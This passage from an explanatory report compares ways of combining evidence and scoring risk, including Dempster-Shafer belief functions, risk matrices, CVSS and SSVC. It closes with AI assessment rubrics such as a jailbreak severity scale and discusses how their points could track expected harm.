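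For the untested model, all the mass is uncommitted, so H has a belief of 0 and a plausibility of 1. After forty balanced tests, the assessor could put 0.5 on H and 0.5 on not-H, leaving nothing uncommitted, so the belief and plausibility of H would both be 0.5.

Shafer's standard example of where such numbers come from is a witness who says that H is true and has a 60% chance of being reliable. If the witness is unreliable, the statement isn't evidence either way, and H may still be true. The testimony therefore puts a mass of 0.6 on H, leaves 0.4 uncommitted, and puts nothing on not-H. Under the rules of probability, by contrast, giving H a probability of 60% means giving not-H 40%. MYCIN's designers had always wanted to avoid that consequence, because their specialists didn't think that weak evidence for a disease was also evidence against it.

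### How the rule combines findings

Dempster's rule multiplies each mass from one finding by each mass from the other and assigns the product to whatever the two together imply. Some pairs contradict each other. The rule discards their products and scales up the others until they add to 1. If K is the total it discards, then

m(A) = (sum of m₁(B) × m₂(C) over all B and C whose overlap is A) / (1 − K)

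Suppose passing one test puts a mass of 2/3 on H, and failing another puts a mass of 1/2 on not-H.

| | Failure: not-H (1/2) | Failure: uncommitted (1/2) |
|---|---|---|
| **Pass: H (2/3)** | contradiction, 1/3 | H, 1/3 |
| **Pass: uncommitted (1/3)** | not-H, 1/6 | uncommitted, 1/6 |

The rule drops the contradictory 1/3 and divides the rest by 2/3. This leaves 1/2 on H, 1/4 on not-H and 1/4 uncommitted, so H has a belief of 0.5 and a plausibility of 0.75. The scaling is like reasoning about two witnesses who contradict each other. They can't both be reliable, so we exclude the case where both are and compare the remaining cases.

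When both findings support H, with masses x and y, nothing contradicts. The only product that doesn't go to H is the one for both findings being uncommitted, (1 − x)(1 − y), so the mass on H is

1 − (1 − x)(1 − y) = x + y − xy

This is MYCIN's formula for agreeing findings, which Gordon and Shortliffe trace to Jakob Bernoulli in 1713. Two witnesses who are each 60% reliable give H a belief of 0.84, because the chance that both are unreliable is 16%. If the second witness is repeating the first, the right answer is 0.6, but the rule still gives 0.84. Shafer states that the rule is for "entirely distinct" bodies of evidence, and it is up to the user to make sure of that.

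*Conjunctive and Disjunctive Combination of Belief Functions* (Denœux, 2007) offers a "cautious rule" for evidence that may overlap. Under this rule, combining a finding with itself changes nothing, so belief stays at 0.6 when the same witness is counted twice. But it also stays at 0.6 when two independent witnesses with the same reliability agree. To get the right answer in both cases, an assessor has to find out how much the sources overlap, as with certainty factors.

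Dempster's rule improves on MYCIN's original rules in two ways. It prevents one contrary finding from cancelling a long list of supporting ones, as could happen under MYCIN's subtraction, and it handles several hypotheses together. In Gordon and Shortliffe's main example, a patient's jaundice comes from hepatitis, cirrhosis, gallstones or pancreatic cancer. One finding supports "hepatitis or cirrhosis" with a mass of 0.6, and another counts against hepatitis with a mass of 0.7. Combining them puts a mass of 0.42 on cirrhosis, although neither finding singled it out. Gordon and Shortliffe had not yet implemented the method in MYCIN.

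### Zadeh's two doctors

In 1979 Lotfi Zadeh, a computer scientist at Berkeley, gave an example where the scaling produces an absurd result. Two doctors examine a patient who has meningitis, concussion or a brain tumour. The first assigns a mass of 0.99 to meningitis and 0.01 to a tumour. The second assigns 0.99 to concussion and 0.01 to a tumour. Their diagnoses overlap only on a tumour, and the product of those two masses is 0.0001. The rule discards the other 0.9999 and divides 0.0001 by itself, so the combined result is that the patient certainly has a tumour, even though both doctors thought it very unlikely.

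Defenders of the rule blame the inputs. The first doctor gave concussion a mass of zero and left nothing uncommitted, and so treated concussion as impossible. The second ruled out meningitis in the same way. If both are right, the patient must have a tumour, however unlikely each doctor thought it. A Bayesian who took the doctors' figures as likelihoods from independent examinations would multiply the same numbers and reach the same conclusion, given any prior that doesn't rule out a tumour.

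Another reply is to discount sources that may be wrong before combining them, as Shafer, Philippe Smets and Rolf Haenni all recommended. To discount a doctor by 1%, the assessor multiplies each of that doctor's masses by 0.99 and leaves the remaining 0.01 uncommitted. The table shows the results of Dempster's rule for Zadeh's figures and for small changes to them. Where a small positive number replaces a zero, it is subtracted from that doctor's 0.99.

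| Inputs | Meningitis | Concussion | Tumour | Uncommitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zadeh's figures | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.0001 in place of each zero | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0 |
| 0.001 in place of each zero | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Both doctors discounted by 1% | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.015 | 0.005 |
| First doctor by 1%, second by 2% | 0.66 | 0.32 | 0.013 | 0.007 |

The defenders are right that the zeros cause the problem. If there is even a one-in-a-thousand chance that each doctor is wrong to exclude the other's diagnosis, the tumour becomes improbable again. But the table also shows that the doctors' reports do little to settle the diagnosis. In the last row, meningitis has twice the support of concussion only because someone trusted the first doctor one percentage point more than the second.

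*A Framework for Non-Monotonic Reasoning About Probabilistic Assumptions*, a mid-1980s paper that repairs a similar example with discounts of 1% and 2%, raises a further difficulty. The theory requires an assessor to judge each source's reliability as if nobody had seen its report, although people naturally trust a source less once another contradicts it. The rule makes part of this adjustment automatically. With both discounts at 1%, the chance that both doctors are reliable falls from 98% before the reports to 0.5% after them. But the rule can't revise the assumption that their errors are independent, for instance if the conflict suggests that someone mixed up the patient's files.

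*Infinite classes of counter-examples to the Dempster's rule of combination* argues that discounting does not fix the rule when the conflict remains high. Haenni's version of the example, which the R Project's *Zadeh Example* recalculates, gives odds of about 50 to 1 against a tumour. *DSmT*, which promotes a rival theory, objects that Haenni solved a modified problem and left the original open. He did, but this hardly counts against the defenders, who argue that nobody should accept the original inputs.

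The three chemists who graded Claude Mythos 5.1 disagreed almost as sharply. If someone translated the one grade of 0 into a mass of 1 on "no material help", no number of other chemists' grades could lower that mass under Dempster's rule.

### Conflict may not be the problem

Dezert, Wang and Tchamova (2012), in *On The Validity of Dempster-Shafer Theory*, try to show that Dempster's rule has problems even without extreme conflict. In their example, the first doctor puts some mass on disease A and the rest on "A or B", which rules out disease C. The second puts some mass on "A or B", some on C, and leaves the rest uncommitted. Suppose the first doctor's masses are 0.7 and 0.3, and the second's are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. The conflict is only 0.2, yet Dempster's rule gives 0.7 to A and 0.3 to "A or B", the same masses the first doctor assigned. The second doctor's evidence has no effect, whatever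 masses the two doctors choose within this pattern.

Tchamova and Dezert (2012), in *On the Behavior of Dempster's Rule of Combination*, describe this as the "dictatorial power" of one source. They reject the defence that the first doctor has ruled C out. They argue that this doctor knows only part of the evidence, so the exclusion of C should be conditional on that part and open to revision. They also offer a theorem that the whole theory rests on a contradiction. They prefer to share the conflicting mass between the hypotheses that produced it, which gives C about 0.055 in the example above.

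They are right that a doctor who writes zero rarely means that no further evidence could matter. But the example doesn't distinguish Dempster's rule from Bayes' rule. The second doctor's report bears only on whether the disease is C, and doesn't favour either A or B over the other. Once C has a probability of zero, a Bayesian would ignore the report too. The example is a good reason never to enter a zero casually in either system, but it falls well short of proving the theory contradictory.

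*A Real Z-box Experiment for Testing Zadeh's Example*, a later paper by Dezert, Tchamova and Han, represents the two doctors with an electrical circuit. Each doctor is a branch that sends current to three lights in proportion to the masses, here 0.9 and 0.1. With both branches switched on, the lights for the two favoured diagnoses each take about 45% of the current and the light for the tumour about 10%. They conclude that nature is consistent with simple averaging and not with Dempster's rule. But currents from two branches add up, so a circuit of this kind could only have produced an average. The result therefore doesn't show what a patient's relatives should believe after hearing from two doctors. If two independent witnesses each gave H a mass of 0.6, the circuit would still give 0.6, with no increase for their agreement.

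### Provable is not the same as probable

Judea Pearl's criticism applies even when the evidence doesn't conflict. *Reasoning with Belief Functions* (Pearl, 1990) interprets the belief in H as the probability that the evidence proves H. With the 60% reliable witness, there is a 60% chance that the testimony establishes H. People usually want the probability that H is true, which is a different quantity. An engineer with a broken circuit asks how likely it is that a component is faulty, not how likely it is that a fault in that component is the only possible explanation for the symptoms.

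Pearl uses an example about a sandwich to show how far belief can diverge from probability. Mary has made either a ham or a turkey sandwich and will pay Paul $1,000 if Peter guesses which. Peter guesses by tossing a coin. Paul has a 50% chance of winning whichever sandwich it is, but the belief that he will win is zero, because neither heads nor tails proves that Peter is right. If Mary reveals which sandwich she made, the belief rises to 0.5, whether it is ham or turkey. Paul would therefore become more confident on hearing news that he knows in advance can't matter. Pearl argues that someone who acted on such beliefs would pay for worthless information.

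Rules with exceptions cause similar trouble. Suppose "if A then B" holds with certainty 0.9 and "if not A then B" with certainty 0.7. Someone who doesn't know whether A is true should believe B to a degree between 0.7 and 0.9. In the usual belief-function encoding, B is provable only if both rules hold, so its belief is 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. An AI safety argument that covers every case separately could lose strength in the same way each time its writer split a case into smaller ones.

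Pearl also showed how to get from belief functions back to Bayes' rule. A finding that supports H with mass p has the same effect on a prior as a likelihood ratio of 1/(1 − p). Heckerman's repaired certainty factor uses the same relation, and the masses of 2/3 and 1/2 in the worked example above come from it. In that example, the plausibility of H was 0.75 and that of not-H was 0.5, so their ratio is 1.5, which is the correct likelihood ratio for one pass and one failure.

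After two passes, the mass on H is 8/9, so its belief is 0.89 and its plausibility is 1. With a prior of 10%, the probability of H is 50%, which is below both numbers. Anyone who treats the belief as a minimum probability would overstate the risk considerably.

Halpern and Fagin (1990), in *Two Views of Belief*, attribute most of the known problems to this kind of confusion. On one view, a belief function is a generalised probability, a lower bound that holds when the exact probabilities are unknown. Updating such a function on new information makes sense, but combining two of them by Dempster's rule does not. On the other view, a belief function represents evidence, which turns a prior probability into a posterior one. Combining two of them then makes sense, but the result isn't a degree of belief until it is applied to a prior. The 0.89 above is evidence in this second sense.

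The puzzle of the three prisoners shows what happens when someone mixes the views. One of three prisoners will be executed, and each has a chance of one third. The first persuades a guard, who knows the answer, to name one of the other two who will go free. If the first prisoner is the one to be executed, the guard could name either, and nobody knows how he would choose. Depending on how he chooses, the first prisoner's probability of execution after hearing a name could be anything from 0 to 1/2. Dempster's rule gives exactly 1/2, with belief and plausibility equal, whichever name the guard gives, even though nobody has learned how he chooses. Fagin and Halpern's updating rule keeps the full range from 0 to 1/2, but Pearl notes that it can't process findings one at a time and has no method for handling uncertain evidence.

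### Concessions on both sides

Shafer agrees with Pearl that belief functions are not bounds on probabilities, and says he chose the name to prevent that reading. In *Response to the Discussion of Belief Functions* (1992), he adds that he doesn't prefer them to direct probabilities. He recommends them for questions where nobody can construct a convincing probability. If the first prisoner has no idea how the guard chooses, for instance, there is no good Bayesian argument either. Smets, another defender, wrote that using belief functions and Dempster's rule "blindly can be very dangerous indeed". According to Pearl's *Rejoinder to Comments on "Reasoning With Belief Functions"*, all the discussants acknowledged problems in using the theory to guide decisions. In his reply, *The validity of Dempster-Shafer belief functions*, Gregory Provan accepts Pearl's argument under its stated assumptions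 but questions whether a theory of uncertainty has to satisfy them.

Pearl accepts that the theory offers a rich language for describing evidence. When people say they are "only 20% sure" of something, they usually mean to raise the listener's confidence in it, and a mass of 0.2 captures this better than a probability of 20%. He suggests using belief functions to record such statements and then converting them into likelihood ratios.

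The two still disagree about whether there is always a probability to be found. Shafer rejects the betting argument for coherence, asking why anyone should have to name one price at which they would both buy and sell a ticket. He also denies that the sandwich example reveals a general principle of reasoning, because the principle relies on conditional probabilities and so makes sense only where probability applies. But he concedes that if someone knows in advance that they will learn either B or not-B, it would be odd for their belief to rise in both cases. Paul is in that position, so Shafer's reply works better for the prisoners example than for the sandwich example.

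Shafer defends Dempster's rule by arguing that it shouldn't apply to the prisoners' case, because the link between the guard's answer and the prisoner's fate is "permanent" and not specific to one occasion. Pearl asked for a precise test of permanence that would exclude the puzzle without also excluding practical uses. He also asked what is lost by replacing a belief function with a likelihood ratio, and complained that nobody had answered. For a yes-or-no question such as whether an AI model crosses a capability threshold, the ratio preserves everything that affects the posterior probability. But it doesn't record how much evidence is uncommitted, which may still help someone decide whether to run more tests.

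### Little use in AI assurance so far

Belief functions are still used elsewhere, and Pichon's *Introduction to belief functions* (2025) lists applications in information fusion, machine learning, reliability and risk analysis. There appear to be few recent proposals to use them for assuring or evaluating AI systems. *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases* (2026) describes a method by Idmessaoud and colleagues for assurance cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe, but the method is for systems in general. Users grade each basic claim on two five-step scales, one for how acceptable the claim is and one for how confident they are in that decision. They must also specify how each claim affects the one above it if it is true and if it is false. The method then uses Dempster-Shafer theory to propagate the grades up to the main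 claim. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), which is about the most advanced AI models, instead expresses confidence in the main claim as a probability.

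## What decision analysis requires of a risk score

One of Pearl's complaints about belief functions was that someone who acted on them might pay for worthless information. Decision analysis, the study of how to choose under uncertainty, applies the same practical test to every score. It starts from the choice someone has to make and works back to the numbers that choice depends on.

### The threshold probability

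Suppose a developer can release an AI model with or without a filter that blocks dangerous requests. The filter costs C, in engineering time and lost customers, whether or not the model is dangerous. Let H again be the hypothesis that the model gives a novice material help towards a severe harm, and p its probability. L is the average loss to expect if H is true and there is no filter. If the filter works perfectly, the developer loses C with it and expects to lose pL without it. The filter is therefore worth having when

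pL > C, or equivalently p > C/L

The ratio C/L is the threshold probability. A filter that costs $10 million and prevents a loss of $200 million has a threshold of 5%. If the filter prevents only a fraction r of the loss, the threshold rises to C/(rL), so a filter that prevents a quarter of the loss has a threshold of 20%.

In the running example, H has a prior of 10%. With a threshold of 5%, the developer should install the filter before running any tests. One failed test wouldn't change that, because it lowers the probability only to 5.3%, but two would, because they lower it to 2.7%. With a threshold of 20%, the prior doesn't justify the filter, but a single pass does, because it raises the probability to 25%. After two passes, MYCIN's rule gives 37.5% and Bayes' rule gives 50%, so this error in combining evidence changes the decision only if the threshold lies between those figures.

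Suppose an evaluator reports a score of 7, using the index that doubles the uplift grade and adds the feasibility grade. Nobody can say whether a 7 means a probability above or below 5%. A company could adopt the rule "install the filter at 7 or above", but it would be guessing. If H has a probability of 1% for some models that score 7 and 30% for others, any cut-off will be wrong for some of them, and the company can't tell from the score which ones.

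### Which arithmetic a scale allows

*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) uses the psychologist S. S. Stevens's classification of measurement scales to explain which calculations make sense for which numbers.

| Scale | What the numbers convey | Arithmetic allowed | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Sameness or difference | None | Kinds of fruit |
| Ordinal | Order | None, only ranking | School grades |
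| Interval | Order and distance | Sums and differences | Temperature in Celsius |
| Ratio | Distance from a true zero | Multiplication and division too | Weight, probability |

On an ordinal scale, any labels that keep the order are equally valid, so a conclusion that depends on the choice of labels has no basis. Suppose two specialists grade AI models for uplift, giving one model 1 and 4 and another 3 and 3. The second model has the higher average, 3 against 2.5. If the top grade were called 10 instead of 4, the first model would have the higher average, 5.5 against 3, even though the specialists' judgments were the same. The median grade from a panel with an odd number of specialists doesn't have this problem, because relabelling can't change which grade is in the middle.

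Comparing pL with C requires more than an ordinal scale. Probability is on a ratio scale. An interval scale is enough for the outcomes, because C and L are both differences between outcomes, and changing the zero point or the unit does not change C/L. A developer can therefore measure outcomes in utility instead of money, and can count 10,000 deaths in one disaster as worse than 10,000 separate deaths.

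### When adding the labels is right

Many organisations label severity and likelihood from 1 to 5 and multiply the two labels. Suppose the severity labels stand for 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 deaths, and the likelihood labels stand for probabilities of 0.001%, 0.01%, 0.1%, 1% and 10%.

| Severity, likelihood | Deaths × probability | Expected deaths | Labels multiplied | Labels added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
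| 5, 1 | 10,000 × 0.001% | 0.1 | 5 | 6 |
| 4, 2 | 1,000 × 0.01% | 0.1 | 8 | 6 |
| 3, 3 | 100 × 0.1% | 0.1 | 9 | 6 |
| 3, 2 | 100 × 0.01% | 0.01 | 6 | 5 |

Multiplying the labels underrates rare catastrophes the most. The first three risks have the same expected loss, but the third's product is nearly twice the first's. The last risk has a tenth of the first's expected loss and still gets a higher product.

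These labels can be added because they are logarithms. A severity label s stands for 10^(s − 1) deaths and a likelihood label l for a probability of 10^(l − 6), so the expected number of deaths is 10^(s + l − 7). Each extra point in the sum multiplies the expected deaths by ten, just as ten extra decibans multiply the odds by ten. A sum of 6 can be converted back to 0.1 expected deaths and compared with the cost of acting.

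Some organisations number their scales downwards, so that 1 is the worst. Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel found this in 5 of the 30 papers they reviewed for *The Risk of Using Risk Matrices*, a paper on the oil industry that the Society of Petroleum Engineers (SPE) summarised in 2014. They point out that the direction of numbering can reverse a ranking. In the table above, the pair (5, 1) has a product of 5 and the pair (3, 3) a product of 9, so (3, 3) looks worse. Numbered downwards, the pairs become (1, 5) and (3, 3). The products are still 5 and 9, but the lower number is now worse, so the ranking reverses. Both pairs sum to 6 in either direction.

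Krisper objects to all arithmetic on ordinal ranks, including in ISO 26262, a safety standard for road vehicles. Its users add ranks for severity, exposure and controllability, and a total of 7 to 10 determines how strict the safety requirements are. But Krisper also describes these ranks as logarithmic. To the extent that they are, adding them approximates multiplying the underlying quantities reasonably well, and the objection applies only where the steps are uneven or nobody has defined them.

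Bands make the result less exact. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* gives an example with a likelihood band from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 per year and a severity band from 1 to 10 fatalities. Two risks in that cell can differ in expected loss by a factor of nearly 100. A risk at the top of its cell can therefore have almost ten times the expected loss of one at the bottom of a cell whose sum is a point higher.

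### When a weighted sum makes sense

An index often combines qualities that are not a probability and a loss, such as how much a model helps and how easily people can get access to it. Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa set out the conditions for doing this in *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976). The overall value of an option with attributes x₁ to xₙ can be written as

v = w₁v₁(x₁) + w₂v₂(x₂) + … + wₙvₙ(xₙ)

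where each v converts one attribute to a common scale, usually from 0 to 1, and each w is a weight. With three or more attributes, the main condition is preferential independence: how someone trades off any group of attributes must not depend on the levels of the others. With only two attributes this is too weak, and the trade-offs between them have to fit together in a further way.

The weights also depend on the ranges. A weight measures how much it matters to move an attribute from the bottom of its range to the top, so no one can say whether uplift is "more important" than feasibility without knowing both ranges. In the index that scored a model at 7, uplift runs from 0 to 4 and counts double, so it can contribute up to 8 points, while feasibility can contribute up to 3. If the evaluator replaced the feasibility scale with a finer one from 0 to 6 and kept the same multipliers, feasibility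 could contribute up to 6 points instead of 3, even though no one had decided that it should count for more.

When the attributes are uncertain, a weighted sum requires a stronger condition: the probabilities of each attribute should matter, but not how the attributes occur together. Suppose one coin toss yields either a model with both high uplift and a feasible plan or a model with neither, while a second toss yields either a model with only the uplift or a model with only the plan. Any weighted sum gives the two tosses the same average score. But if a weapon requires both uplift and a plan, only the first toss can end in disaster.

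Accurate predictions can also justify using a weighted sum. Eight to Late's *On the limitations of scoring methods for risk analysis* (2009), a post on a management blog, notes that simple linear models can outperform intuition, provided someone checks their predictions against reality. Such checks require recorded outcomes, which are scarce for catastrophic harms.

### What a risk matrix can rank

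A risk matrix is a grid with bands of likelihood along one side and bands of severity along the other. Its cells are coloured, typically green for acceptable, yellow for "monitor" and red for unacceptable. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), Louis Anthony Cox asked how well these colours can agree with probability times severity when both run from 0 to 1. Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains the argument.

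Cox requires at minimum that every risk in a red cell be larger than every risk in a green one. Risks of equal size lie on a downward-sloping curve, because a higher probability must be offset by a lower severity, but the borders between cells are vertical or horizontal. If a red cell and a green cell shared an edge, the curve through the middle of that edge would have some green points above it and some red points below it, so red and green cells can't share an edge. Cox adds that a small increase in both probability and severity should never move a risk directly from green to red, and that cells containing equal risks should have the same colour as far as possible. With three colours, these conditions allow only one pattern for a 3×3 or 4×4 grid, in which the whole left column and bottom row are green.

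That pattern is of little use for catastrophes. In an evenly divided 3×3 grid, the bottom row covers every probability up to a third, so a 0.001% chance and a 10% chance of the worst outcome fall in the same green cell, although the second is 10,000 times as likely. Logarithmic bands help by placing equal risks along a straight diagonal. The bottom row then no longer has to be green, provided the lowest band stops above zero, but red and green cells still can't share an edge.

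Krisper repeats an example in which Cox and colleagues applied a US military standard, MIL-STD-882C, to two fuel leaks. One leak spills an ounce five times an hour, and the other spills 10 pounds once a week. Both arguably count as "frequent", but a one-ounce spill is a negligible hazard and a 10-pound spill is at least a marginal one, so the first leak is rated medium and the second high. Yet the first leak loses 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much as the second.

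Cox also showed that a matrix can do worse than guessing. Suppose a 2×2 matrix divides frequency and severity at one half, with the high-high cell rated high, the low-low cell rated low and the other two rated medium. Suppose also that every risk lies on the line frequency = 0.75 − severity. In the low cell, frequency and severity are both between 0.25 and 0.5, and their product, the size of the risk, is at least 0.125. In the medium cells, one of them is below 0.25 and the product is below 0.125. Every risk rated medium is therefore smaller than every risk rated low. If the risks are spread evenly along the line, a user who follows the ratings and tosses a coin when they are equal picks the larger of two risks 28% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

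A negative correlation between frequency and severity isn't enough to cause the complete reversal, although summaries of Cox's result often give it as the condition. If the risks lie on the line frequency = 1.25 − severity, they fall in the medium and high cells, and every high risk is larger than every medium one. In this grid, the complete reversal occurs when frequency and severity add up to a constant between 0.5 and 1, so that the middle of the line passes through the low cell.

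Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, looked for the problem in Canadian data on twelve infections transmissible by blood transfusion. They expected a negative correlation between frequency and severity, since health services work hardest to make the gravest hazards rare, and found one of −0.81. But their matrix, which had logarithmic bands, ranked the real infections correctly wherever it gave them different colours. They produced a reversal only by adding invented risks based on a curve fitted to the data. Range compression was a bigger practical problem, as risks in the green category differed by a factor of 1,000. Their quantitative benchmark is also open to question, because it makes Epstein–Barr virus 900 times as great a risk as HIV. Epstein–Barr was far more common among donors, but the comparison also depends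 on severity figures that the researchers assigned by judgement.

Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel found that most of the oil-industry papers they examined broke Cox's colouring rules. They also varied the boundaries between bands and found that small changes could reorder the risks. In one of their example matrices, the top category starts at $20 million, so a loss of that size falls in the same category as a loss of $50 billion, roughly what BP lost in the Macondo blowout.

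Some of these faults can be fixed. *Warnings based on risk matrices* (Taggart and Wilke, 2025) presents a matrix for weather warnings that corrects a fault in existing ones. Suppose a forecaster gives a 9% chance each to moderate, severe and extreme rain, and an existing matrix requires at least 10% in some category for a warning. It produces no warning, although the chance of at least moderate rain is 27%. Another forecast, with an 11% chance of moderate rain and no chance of anything worse, produces a yellow warning. Taggart and Wilke therefore define the categories as "moderate or worse", "severe or worse" and "extreme", with numerical limits for each. The forecaster gives a probability for every category, and the highest resulting level becomes the warning. They call the design coherent because the level can't fall when likelihood or severity rises. This is weaker than obeying the rules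 of probability, but the design also lets an agency check the forecasters' probabilities against the weather that follows.

### The CVSS formula and a table of decisions

Software security has a widely used index of its own, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates the severity of software flaws from 0 to 10. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) describes a rubric that Anthropic explicitly modelled on it, for techniques that get past an AI model's safeguards. In version 3.1 of CVSS, a user rates a flaw on eight qualities. When the damage stays within the component that has the flaw, the formula is

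impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − c)(1 − i)(1 − a)]

exploitability = 8.22 × the product of four coefficients

score = impact + exploitability, rounded up to one decimal place and capped at 10

Here c, i and a stand for the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability, and each is 0, 0.22 or 0.56 for a rating of none, low or high. If there is no impact, the score is 0. The expression in square brackets is MYCIN's formula for agreeing findings, extended to three inputs. That formula follows from probability theory when the inputs are the known reliabilities of witnesses, but in CVSS 0.22 is only a number assigned to the word "low".

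Spring, Hatleback and colleagues (2021) object in *Time to Change the CVSS?* that the formula turns ordinal ratings into decimals and calculates with them without formal or empirical justification. The addition in the last step is especially hard to defend if people read the score as risk. For a flaw with the greatest possible impact, going from the easiest conditions for an attacker to the hardest divides exploitability by 32 but lowers the score only from 9.8 to 6.0. If exploitability were proportional to the chance of an attack, the expected loss would fall 32-fold. Art Manion, one of the critics, says in TechTarget's *CERT/CC's Art Manion says CVSS scoring needs to be replaced* that CVSS has major problems, and the article reports the critics' view that too many organisations use the base score to measure their own risk.

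CVSS-SIG, the working group behind version 2, recorded that it was adjusting the formulas partly to spread out scores that had bunched together. Even so, 2,592 combinations of ratings in version 3.1 share 101 possible scores, according to an analysis on dotat.at. *Measuring the Common Vulnerability Scoring System Base Score Equation*, by Mell, Spring and colleagues, compared the version 3 formula with the judgement of the experts who maintain it and found a close but imperfect match. The match supports the formula as a summary of expert opinion about severity, but it doesn't make the score a probability or an expected loss. Version 4.0, released in 2023, replaced the formula with an expert ranking of 270 groups of rating combinations.

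*Prioritizing Vulnerability Response* (Spring, Householder and colleagues, 2021) proposes a different approach called Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization, or SSVC. An organisation answers a few questions about a flaw and follows the answers through a decision tree to an action, without computing a score. In June 2026 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2026) ordered federal agencies to set their patching deadlines by four such questions: whether attackers are known to have exploited the flaw, whether the affected system is publicly exposed, whether attackers can automate the attack, and whether it gives them partial or total control. CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* lists the outcomes for all sixteen combinations of answers.

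| Known exploitation | Publicly exposed | Automatable | Control | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | No | Partial | 14 days |
| No | No | Yes | Total | 60 days |
| Yes | Yes | No | Partial | 14 days |
| No | Yes | Yes | Total | 3 days |

No point system could reproduce this table. In the first two rows, known exploitation is more urgent than automation and total control together, so it would need more points than those two combined, but in the last two rows it would need fewer. Exposure is the same within each pair of rows, so its points cancel out. Preferential independence fails here, probably for good reason, since automation is less useful to attackers who can't reach the system from a public network.

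The table is also consistent in a simpler way, since a worse answer to any question never allows more time. But it contains no probabilities or costs. Each deadline implies that the danger of waiting longer outweighs the trouble of patching sooner, and an agency that wants to challenge that judgement has no figures to examine. The method also gets harder to use as questions are added, because officials can debate sixteen rows one by one but not the 2,592 combinations in CVSS.

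### The case for cheap tools

Defenders of risk matrices seldom base their case on the accuracy of the rankings. Vatanpour and colleagues think that building a matrix can start a valuable discussion among staff about what might go wrong and how well prepared they are, provided that the result informs the decision rather than determining it. Julian Talbot (2018), a risk practitioner, values matrices for giving timely results in workshops, but concedes that inexperienced or biased users can produce misleading ratings. In CyberScoop's *Infosec pros*, security specialists similarly defend CVSS as the best shared way to communicate severity.

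There is little evidence that these benefits lead to better decisions. Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel looked for published studies showing that matrices improve risk management and found none. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) reports two online experiments with 2,699 participants in total. In the first, each person saw two flood risks, either on a matrix or in a short paragraph, and answered questions about them. The matrices were not always better than the text. A leaflet from the Winton Centre, the Cambridge group behind the research, reports that people using a common design got only 7 of 18 comparisons right.

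The matrix was hard to understand partly because its labels were evenly spaced, while the likelihood bands rose fivefold at each step. Comprehension improved when the labels were 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625. The Winton Centre also found that people preferred changes that moved a risk from one colour to another, and that highly numerate people were the most likely to show this bias. The participants were members of the public answering questions alone, so the results are weak evidence of what a matrix does for a group of specialists. But they count against the claim that a matrix lets people compare risks at a glance.

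Using bands also saves less effort than it seems to. Someone who puts a risk in a band from 10% to 40% has already judged its probability, and writing down 30% takes no longer. Oil IT Journal's *Fatal flaws in risk matrix* reports that when oil-industry practitioners defended matrices as good communication tools, Bratvold replied that matrices led to "the wrong conversation" and that sound analysis didn't require elaborate simulations.

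A matrix with numerical bands can still save work as a first screen. Suppose a cell covers 100 to 1,000 deaths and probabilities from 0.1% to 1%, so the expected loss is between 0.1 and 10 deaths, and a precaution would remove the risk entirely. If the precaution must prevent at least 0.05 expected deaths to justify its cost, it is worthwhile for every risk in the cell, and nobody needs a better estimate. If it must prevent at least 20, it is worthwhile for none of them. If it must prevent at least 1, someone has to estimate the probability and the loss more closely, because the cell includes risks above and below that threshold.

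## AI rubrics that add or average points

Four rubrics from 2026 treat AI systems roughly as CVSS treats software flaws, by turning ratings into points and the points into one score. One rates ways around a model's safeguards, another rates add-ons for AI agents, a third rates a model's balance of safety and capability, and the fourth rates a model's record of refusing harmful requests. All four scores are indexes, so the rules for combining evidence don't apply to them directly. But two of them have a form that could express expected harm, so one can work out what their points would have to mean for the scores to measure it.

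### Anthropic's scale for jailbreaks

A jailbreak is an unusual way of prompting an AI model that gets past its safeguards. Anthropic published a draft scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks in mid-2026, when it restored worldwide access to its model Claude Fable 5. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, reports that the scale is meant to help companies and governments discuss the risks. They had just disagreed about a jailbreak of Fable 5. According to Resilient Cyber, Amazon researchers allegedly found a way past the model's safeguards, and on June 12 the US government imposed export controls that led Anthropic to suspend it.

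The scale is called Cyber Jailbreak Severity, or CJS. Anthropic defines four axes:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools. The top score of 4 means that the output matches an expert's or greatly speeds experts up, with severe consequences if someone misuses it.
- Breadth is how many targets or kinds of attack the same technique works on. A technique that works on a single vulnerability scores 0.
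- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill with language models an attacker needs to turn a known technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker can obtain the technique. A public technique gets full marks. One that takes months of specialist work, or that a trusted reporter keeps confidential, gets 0.

The formula is a plain sum:

total = capability gain + breadth + ease of weaponization + discoverability

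A table converts the total into a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). If capability gain is 0, the scoring stops and the level is CJS-0. Assessors may raise the table's level but may not lower it.

Anthropic describes the scale as "logarithmic in spirit", with each level several times more serious than the last, and says the real-world risk a jailbreak creates is a major consideration. The score is therefore an index meant to track expected harm.

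### When the four axes can be added

The expected harm from a jailbreak is roughly the number of attackers who obtain the technique (discoverability), times the share of them who can make it work (ease of weaponization), times the number of things they can attack with it (breadth), times the extra damage per attack (capability gain). If each point multiplies the corresponding quantity by the same factor on every axis, the total score is a logarithm of this product, so adding the points is correct, just as it is for logarithmic labels for deaths and likelihood.

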